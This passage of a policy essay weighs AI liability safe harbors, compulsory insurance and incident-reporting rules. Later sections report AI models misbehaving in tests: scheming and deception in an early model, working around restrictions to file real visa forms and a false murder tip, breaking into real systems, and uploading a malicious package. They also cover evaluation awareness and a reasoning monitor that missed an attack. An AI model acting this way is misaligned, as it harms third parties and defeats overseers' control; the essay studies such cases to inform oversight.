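PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill and warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Another OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

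The bill's supporters soon backed away from the liability shield. Within a week of the first press reports in April, Cunningham wrote that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May, Niedermeyer told the Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the safe harbor. She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on liability as an endorsement. Transformer published her statement in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which also noted that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

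The bill's text makes this explanation hard to accept in full. Developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing. A company that read the bill before testifying would have known that it was mainly about liability.

OpenAI had, however, asked for consistent standards before. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks in place of compliance with its own rules (Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a hostile commentary, called this regulatory arbitrage. The Illinois bill, SB 3444, contained much the same federal and international routes, which supports OpenAI's account of its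 aims. But the bill would have taken away victims' claims for damages, whereas Lehane had asked for relief from state regulation.

If OpenAI proposed the shield, this is one of the plainest cases of attempted blame avoidance in the record of AI rules. Cunningham's description suggests that the company originated the bill, but it does not establish who wrote the liability clause. Drafts from before February 4 could settle that. The shield never took effect, but it brought OpenAI a good deal of public blame. Anthropic opposed the bill against its own narrow legal interest, since the shield would have protected it too, but it gave up little because experts already expected the bill to fail.

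The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate repeatedly extended the committee's deadline and then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, so no senator had to vote on the shield. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the rival bill, had said that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An advocacy group that asks about "exempting" companies is likely to get that answer, but even a much smaller majority would have made the shield awkward to defend.

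### The bill that Illinois passed

Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. According to Transformer, the bill became SB 315, which both companies endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*).

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
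|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Only to gain protection | Required of large developers | Required of large developers from 2028 |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty for breaking the plan | None | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
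| Victims' lawsuits | Barred for critical harms, under the bill's conditions | Not mentioned | Existing rights kept, no new ones |
| Outcome | Returned to Assignments | Reworked as SB 315 | Signed |

SB 3261 would have judged developers partly by the risk their models posed. It required large developers to write a plan that, if it worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. The bill provided only for penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, which the attorney general would have had to seek in court. It gave families no new right to sue, although Munis reported that developers would be "held liable" for serious harm to children.

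The final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, dropped the ban, the standard for the plan and the provisions on children. It requires developers to describe how they approach catastrophic risk and then do what they described. It made the auditors more independent but omitted the attorney general's explicit right to read an unredacted audit report. Both lobbying and blame avoidance could explain dropping the ban, which relieved developers of a duty and spared the attorney general from having to decide, perhaps after a disaster, what risk had been reasonable.

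One amendment clarified that the law creates no civil liability. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes the amendments as a group to requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but doesn't identify who requested this one. The amendment is much narrower than SB 3444's shield. Victims can't sue a developer merely for breaking this law, but they keep every right they already had. The families in the hospital case could still sue for negligence, and could try to use the developer's failure to follow its safety plan as evidence of carelessness.

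### California gives up the duty of care

California had already moved from a duty to be careful to a duty to publish. Under *SB 1047*, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, a developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release a model that did. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance and describe how they had checked it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

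An earlier draft contained something close to a safe harbor, a "limited duty exemption" that developers could claim for models they could reasonably show lacked hazardous abilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, lists the removal of that exemption among the committee's amendments. The bill therefore became stricter in that respect before it reached Newsom, who vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

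Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. The bill did not make developers liable for their models' harms, and he ended one social media post about it with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. The bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to the Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025). To address opponents' concerns, legislators also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty.

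The committee's explanation is good evidence that opposition from industry shaped these changes. It doesn't show why Wiener had already dropped liability, though the veto gave him an obvious reason to write a bill that could pass. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the industry had attacked SB 1047's liability provisions and then complained that SB 53 would require needless paperwork and expose trade secrets. Companies objected to more than liability, and dropping it did not win their support.

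"No liability" in SB 53 meant no new liability, so Californians can still sue developers under ordinary law. Another 2025 measure, AB 316, makes that easier by barring a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In a supporting letter, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that without this rule victims would have no recourse, because an AI system has no bank account or insurance. The rule removes one way of shifting blame, but a victim must still prove the rest of the case.

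### Defences in Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas instead offered companies a defence against state penalties if they followed a recognised framework for managing risk. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. If the attorney general brought a case, a company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise followed the latest version of a framework such as NIST's.

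That defence never helped anyone, because Colorado postponed the law until June 30, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that May. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had by then sued over the original law, alleging that it was unconstitutional.

The Texas law took effect on January 1, 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing that includes attacks on its own system, or by following a state agency's guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence matters less in Texas than it did in Colorado because the main Texas prohibitions already require intent. A company that built a system to manipulate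 people into harming themselves would probably know this before any routine review.

Both defences reward a company for looking for problems, whereas SB 3444 could have rewarded it for not looking. They also do little to limit victims' rights to sue, because they apply when the state seeks a penalty and leave ordinary negligence claims intact. Their weakness is that NIST's framework describes a process for managing risk but does not set a level of safety, so a company can follow the process and still accept a risk that most people would refuse.

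### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

In June 2025, the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in their work. A tool's developer would be immune from lawsuits by a professional's clients if it had published the tool's specifications and known limitations and had not acted recklessly or dishonestly. It would lose this immunity if it failed to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new type of failure, and that omission caused the harm. Congress has not passed the bill.

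Suppose a diagnostic program often misses tumours in scans from one make of machine. If the developer discloses this and a doctor relies on the program anyway, there is a good argument for holding the doctor responsible, since the doctor could have ordered another test. The argument is weaker if the doctor has four minutes per patient and the warning is on page 60. The doctor would then be the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe, and the developer would have little financial reason to fix the flaw.

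The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to sue. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty and that the system's output had caused the damage, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the output. These rules would have helped victims who could see what a system did but could not find out why.

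The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Companies had lobbied against the directive, and the American government was criticising European technology rules at the time. Either could have influenced the decision, but so could a real deadlock among governments. European victims can still claim for injuries under a revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

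The newest American proposal also favours victims. In October 2026, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their AI agents cause harm (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Users usually accept terms of service that limit what they can claim, but a third party, such as a stranger whom an agent defrauds, has not accepted those terms. Trahan was also working with the Republican Jay Obernolte on a wider AI bill, so the draft may be partly a bargaining position.

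A right to sue can also protect legislators from blame, because it lets Congress leave judges and juries to decide which precautions were reasonable. Fiorina's analysis of delegation therefore applies to the CLAIM Act as well as to a safe harbor, and neither text is good evidence that its sponsor feared blame.

### When a safe harbor is worth having

A developer that can't predict what a court will consider reasonable may delay a useful model or spend money on records for its lawyers. A safe harbor that states the duties in advance is most attractive where experts already agree on a precaution, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. A developer that knows this precaution will bring legal protection has reason to pay for it before any court requires it.

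The earlier worked example doesn't justify SB 3444's threshold, though supporters can also point to it. In that example, a safe harbor that required real care could make people safer than liability alone if the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. A company of that size could pay for an accident that did $2 billion of damage, even though a valuation isn't cash and would fall after a catastrophe. A legislator worried about bankruptcy could set the threshold far higher, or cap the amount a developer owes instead of reducing it to zero.

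The main objection is that developers can often meet the conditions with documents alone. Munis quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, who calls SB 3444 a "very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection. More specific conditions can go out of date, leaving a developer protected in 2028 for passing a test that was demanding in 2026 but has become trivial. Colorado and Texas tried to avoid this by referring to the latest version of a framework, so their laws depend on NIST to keep its documents current.

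Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches has a sensible transition rule. A company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against certain lawsuits, and when the framework changes, the company has a year to comply with the new version. An AI law might need a shorter period because models change so quickly.

Even under a well-designed safe harbor, someone has to bear the loss. If a protected developer's model helped cause an epidemic, the victims under SB 3444 would have had to seek compensation from the attackers, their own insurers or the state, as the bill created no fund for them. A legislature that wants to protect careful developers could pay victims from a levy on the industry, so that compensation would not depend on who was to blame.

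### Compulsory insurance

The usual model is the liability scheme for the American nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry insurance, and since 1975 they have also had to contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any reactor costs more than its own insurance covers. In return, the law caps what the industry can owe. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, according to an article in PPC Land. The article also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who thinks requiring AI companies to carry insurance would push insurers to work out the actual risks.

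Insurance reduces risk only if safer developers pay noticeably lower premiums, and a limit on coverage can prevent that. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million. Suppose also that a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so a premium discount would not be enough to persuade the developer to pay for it.

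Insurance works much better for smaller accidents. If the model has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the same policy covers all of the damage. Halving the risk saves the insurer $10 million a year, so it could offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution. Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for fraud, data loss and ordinary hacking than for an engineered epidemic. For the largest risks, the policy limit would have to be far higher, or the government would have to require the precaution directly.

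Insurers must also be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. They have decades of accident records for cars but almost no such records for frontier models. A single flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, which makes the risk hard to spread. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Legally requiring developers to carry insurance might create a market, or it might give a few insurers an effective veto over who can build AI models.

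A shared pool gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. In 1979, reactor operators founded an organisation to inspect one another's plants, though fear of stricter regulation after Three Mile Island could alone explain that. Weil also cautions against copying only part of the nuclear system. The government licenses and inspects reactors, and experts broadly know how to make them safe. Capping AI developers' liability without comparable regulation would, in his view, be like giving up on preventing the worst accidents. Combining compulsory insurance with SB 3444's shield would also make little sense, since an insurer that never has to pay for a catastrophe has no reason to charge more to developers who are more likely to cause one.

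### Protection that ends when safeguards fail

A legislature could instead make protection depend on continuing evidence that a developer's safeguards work. A developer might publish a limit, such as one successful attack in 1,000 attempts, and keep its protection as long as independent tests showed a success rate no higher than that. In the hospital case, one attack in 200 succeeded in the tests, so the developer would not have qualified until it had repaired the model. If the same weakness had been discovered after the developer qualified, the developer would have had a deadline to fix it.

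This would reward the developer for a safer model and let the required repairs change as attackers learn. The RISE Act's 30-day rule is a mild version that requires the developer to disclose a failure but not to fix it. A stronger rule would also need to specify who sets the limit. If developers set their own, a cautious company with a strict limit could lose its protection while a careless one with a loose limit kept it.

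A rule that punishes people for what they know can also lead them to avoid finding out. A developer might stop testing its model after release or forbid outsiders to probe it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring regular tests, protecting researchers who report weaknesses in good faith, and counting their reports as notice to the company. They could also make the developer prove that it met the conditions, which would spare victims the kind of obstacle Michigan patients faced when a court made their lawsuits depend on the FDA finding fraud.

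### Licensed private regulators

Under a third design, the government licenses several private bodies to write and enforce safety standards, and developers choose among them. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, followed this design. As introduced, it would have given developers certified by one of these bodies a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general would have licensed the bodies and could have revoked their licences. The legislature did not enact the bill that year.

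Private regulators might attract better engineers than a government agency can and revise their tests faster. Competition could also lead them to cheaper ways of achieving the same safety. But developers would pay their regulator and could switch to a more lenient one, as companies could choose among credit rating agencies. Because the certificate would protect an AI developer from lawsuits, it would be worth even more than a high rating was to a bank's borrowers, and regulators would face strong pressure to grant it.

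The design works only if the government can recognise a bad private regulator and close it down. Catastrophes are too rare to show which regulators are bad, and by the time one happens it is too late to prevent the harm. Officials would need to examine a sample of certified models themselves, which requires some of the expertise they had hoped to get from the private sector. They could also make private regulators share the cost of accidents they should have prevented, but credit rating agencies refused to let their ratings be quoted in 2010, which suggests that some regulators would leave the market.

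Connecticut's legislature passed a more cautious version in 2026, a voluntary pilot programme for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. A pilot could help show whether such organisations find flaws that developers missed and whether developers then fix them. The evidence would be most useful if officials sent the same models to more than one organisation, so they could see whether some were easier to satisfy than others before any legislature granted legal protection based on their approval.

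## AI reviews and incident reporting in operation

Companies and government institutes have been testing frontier models for several years, while legislators have been arguing about who may block a release and who pays for an accident. Published accounts describe flaws this testing caught and failures it missed.

### What testing has changed

One of the clearest successes was the US government's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. The government's testing centre at NIST studied the product before its launch in July 2025 and later attacked the released version. OpenAI reported that the centre's staff could take over a user's session about half the time by combining two previously unknown security flaws with a way of misleading the model. The company fixed the flaws within one business day.

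The British AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also found a way past Anthropic's safeguards that worked on almost any harmful question. Anthropic said it had redesigned those safeguards instead of blocking that one method. Both companies chose what to publish and had reason to show that cooperation works. But neither government body could have blocked a release, so these cases are decent evidence that a purely advisory review can make a product safer. Nobody can tell whether criminals would otherwise have found the same flaws.

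It is often unclear whether an outside reviewer changed the outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour, which they attributed largely to the version's willingness to obey harmful instructions. They reduced the problem before release, and would probably have done so without Apollo's warning.

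Testing can also lead a company to restrict a model. Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026 but released a public version only in June, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic most likely waited because the model could find flaws in widely used software. The public version quietly downgraded some requests that raised national security concerns, and after complaints Anthropic agreed to tell users when this happened. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that Anthropic also restricted many biology questions on newer models such as Claude Fable 5, because it could no longer give the assurance about biological research that it had given for earlier models. Some scientists with harmless questions will now get no answer.

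### What testing missed

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* covers tests of how safely the model acts on its own and a wider assessment of its behaviour. In May 2026, heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on Anthropic's test of "agentic misalignment", which checks, among other things, whether a model will use blackmail.

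On July 18, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a site that collects tips from the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages belonged to the tip site, and the model filled in the form as someone who might know something. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the Philadelphia police. The perfect score may have been quite accurate, but it measured a different kind of misconduct.

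Four more serious incidents happened during the testing itself. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to involve attacking a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic regularly runs these tests before a release, so the harm arose from pre-deployment review. Anthropic wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe.

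More tests of the same kind would hardly have helped. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of similar exercises and found the first three incidents in six runs, roughly one in 23,500. When Anthropic later rebuilt the situation, with mixed signs about whether the internet was real and no permitted way to solve the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs. Ten tests under these conditions would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but nobody had thought to run them.

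Anthropic has since added such tests to its pre-release reviews. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30 percent of runs. That is a large improvement, but the incident reports can't explain all of it, because the biased reasoning behind the worst incident had already been declining from one model to the next. A good result may also mean little if a model suspects it is being tested. The British institute reported in December 2026 that one model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

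Sign-offs can also be wrong about whether safeguards are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic corrected an earlier one. The same document covers a second failure, which an outside tip exposed in April 2026. A few contractors had used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work, including an early version of Mythos. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

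### Counting successes and failures

No agency publishes a list of either kind of case. Public accounts give at least six changes that followed testing: the repair of ChatGPT Agent, the reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, the redesign at Anthropic, the changes to Opus 4, the delay of Mythos and the limits on biology questions. They also give at least eight incidents:

| Incident | Number |
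|---|---|
| Claude models break into real systems during exercises | 4 |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 1 |
| An incident that the British institute reported while testing Mythos 5 | 1 |
| The false police tip | 1 |
| A model files visa applications on a live government website | 1 |

Only the police tip clearly involved a model that had passed its pre-release review. OpenAI also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, some of which may overlap with other cases.

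Comparing six with eight would be a mistake because both counts can miss cases. Companies make many small fixes before a release without announcing them, and a government institute's findings are usually confidential. The public may never hear of a model that a company abandons after bad test results. Incidents are also easy to miss. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that companies often disclosed such break-ins weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

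The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's first search missed some records, and the company discovered the fourth break-in only in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. A competitor that had searched a thousandth as many records might have reported no incidents and looked safer. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose will therefore penalize those that search more thoroughly.

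### The demand for immediate disclosure

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a new group of cases, in most of which a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the best-known case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load and the model found the real form on the State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

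Anthropic itself had told the agencies and the White House. The administration responded the same day through the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump had created at the end of September. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or attempts to dodge responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but did not specify the consequences. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a reporting system, but discussed no new laws or rules.

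Officials who only wanted to avoid blame would have had some reason not to ask for these reports, because once the government has received a warning, journalists can ask what it did about it. But one of the models had just filed forms on a federal website, and the administration might have looked foolish if it had done nothing. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies. The timing is equally consistent with wanting to look firm and wanting to know about the next incident.

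The Philadelphia case shows why "immediately" needs a definition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. The model sent it on July 18, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it on October 7. Only the last week or two of those 81 days came after the company knew, so a rule requiring disclosure within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay very little compared with better monitoring.

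*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the most direct way for a test to file a real form, whether or not the model behaves well. It could also make tests less realistic, and so easier for a model to recognise.

### What the federal agencies asked for

The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary. In *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, Townsend (2026) divides them into preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting.

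The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or security measures. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a hacker tricks the agent into the same actions, the agencies count them as instructed and treat the hacker as the main cause. The visa applications therefore fit the definition well, but the hospital attack would not, because a criminal gang directed it.

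A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent in a test finds an open internet connection, and a filter stops the agent from using it. The company learns, without anyone being hurt, that its test environment is faulty. Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA provide much the same kind of warning.

NIST, NSA and CISA also ask companies to score the severity of incidents, hold drills and check that an agent is properly contained before they restart it. These steps could reduce harm even if no federal official reads the reports. But a company could instead adopt the procedures on paper without carrying them out, as hospitals did with some surgical checklists. An outside auditor's most useful check would be whether staff can shut down an agent during an unannounced drill.

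### Who would get the legal relief?

On November 12, the administration appeared to change its approach. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Eastland (2026) relies on an unnamed official who said the task force had advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to get AI companies to report critical incidents. The official said existing enforcement standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

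Reuters described the same meeting differently. According to Constantin, who relays its story, the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and, separately, legal relief for banks, energy firms and emergency services that disclose weaknesses and attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that Reuters described possible approaches and did not report that any protection had been adopted.

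A later Bloomberg report, relayed in the Korean news story *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), suggests broader relief. The administration was reportedly planning a presidential memo on a safe harbor for people and companies that voluntarily report security weaknesses or incidents. Agencies would have 12 months to prepare their measures, and companies would remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a recurrence. The safe harbor as described could cover both a developer and a bank, but this can't be confirmed without the memo's official text.

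Even generous wording might not cover the cases that started the argument. All three accounts concern cybersecurity, but the false tip and the visa applications involved no break-in. The existing federal law on sharing information about cyberattacks is similarly limited because it protects only specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It was due to expire on December 11, and *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups had asked Congress to extend it. An agency's promise to treat a company leniently also cannot stop the company's victims from suing it.

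Raising the penalty for concealing an incident and lowering the cost of reporting it can be equally effective at getting a company to report what it already knows. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer 10 in penalties and legal fees, while concealing it costs 50 if somebody finds out. The developer will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10/50, or 20 percent. Either raising the penalty for concealment to 250 or cutting the cost of reporting to 2 lowers this threshold to 4 percent.

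The difference lies in whether the developer looks for incidents. If the penalty applies only to incidents it knew about, a developer under the October approach would expect to pay 10 for each incident it found and nothing for those it never noticed. Relief cuts the expected penalty for each incident found to 2, but still gives the developer no reason to pay for the search, so the law would also have to require monitoring.

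### The same report as lesson and evidence

While the task force was considering relief, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was gathering evidence. According to Eastland, the commission raised the threat of legal action over product safety days after the White House accord. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company's private record of a failure could matter a great deal if its public statements were more reassuring.

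Companies learn from one another's reports. OpenAI published a full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, and Anthropic then tested its own models in a situation based partly on that attack. Anthropic also released the record of its worst incident so that other researchers could study it. Its analysis found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated.

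A lawyer could use the same pages to argue that Anthropic's monitoring was inadequate. Hoefer points out that a candid report may say what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which helps a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Members of Congress have already followed up on such details in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They asked Anthropic for a second time whether it or its testing partner had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. They also noted that OpenAI had quarantined the model involved in its own incident and postponed its largest planned training run, and asked whether Anthropic would do anything comparable.

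Reporting quickly makes the problem worse, because early reports are often wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. In September, after more analysis, it withdrew that explanation and said it had been too quick to accept what the models said they believed. Even an honest company will sometimes have to correct itself if it discloses within days. If regulators treat the correction as proof that the first version was deceptive, the company's lawyers will advise it to delay disclosure.

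Anthropic disclosed so much anyway, which is evidence against the idea that companies always hide what could be used against them. But its motives were probably mixed. The affected agencies might have found out for themselves, and a company that reports first can choose how to describe the events. Anthropic also filed for a stock market listing later in October, and investors could have sued if it had kept serious incidents quiet.

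### Choices in designing a reporting rule

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. These aims can conflict, because wider reporting rules produce more documents for an opponent to demand. Wider rules may also lead to the defensive over-reporting that banks are known for.

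One solution is to protect a company's analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the facts in them. An AI law could likewise stop lawyers from quoting a company's explanation of an incident but let them obtain the original logs, so victims would still have their evidence even though they would lose a convenient summary. The protection should not cover a company that lies in its report or fails to fix the problem.

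It also matters who receives the reports. Pilots trust NASA partly because it can't suspend their licences. An AI company that reported to NIST would have similar confidence only if the FTC couldn't get the file just by asking NIST for it. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey that would create a separate federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies. Such a board could check a company's account independently. To investigate its own incidents, Anthropic hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and gave it access to staff and records for an initial eight weeks. That is better than Anthropic investigating itself, but Anthropic agreed to the terms, and other companies don't have to do the same.

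California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Counting from discovery is fair to a developer that could not have known sooner, but it rewards one that rarely checks. Counting from the incident itself would penalise even careful companies for well-hidden failures. A better rule might keep the deadline tied to discovery and separately require developers to examine a minimum share of the model's activity.

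### The data that would show whether any of this works

Useful evidence about reviews can be collected without waiting for a catastrophe. The most informative record would include what the developer planned to release, what the reviewers found, and how often the same attack worked before and after the repair. Reviewers could also retest some models several months later. To separate the reviewer's contribution from the developer's, each could write down the flaws it has found before they compare lists.

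Auditors could examine a random sample of each model's activity instead of counting incident reports. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action that nobody instructed in 10 of every million runs, and a new rule halves that rate. If auditors sampled a million runs before the rule and a million after, they would expect to find about ten cases and then about five, a difference that could easily be chance. With ten million runs each time, they would expect about 100 and then about 50, which would be convincing evidence of a drop. Anthropic's search of 481 million records suggests that samples of this size are affordable, since software filtered the records first and left 9.2 million for Claude to review.

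Researchers could also check directly whether companies learn from one another. They could rebuild a reported incident as a test, run it on other developers' models before those developers received the report, and run it again on the versions released afterwards. If the failure rate fell faster than for similar unreported problems, reporting would be the likely reason.

Nobody appears to collect such figures across companies yet, though Anthropic has published some about its own models. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. From 2027, California must publish an anonymous summary each year of the incidents reported to it. Its definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and serious losses of control, so a false police tip would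 probably not appear. Without the number of runs, a total also could not show whether models were becoming safer.
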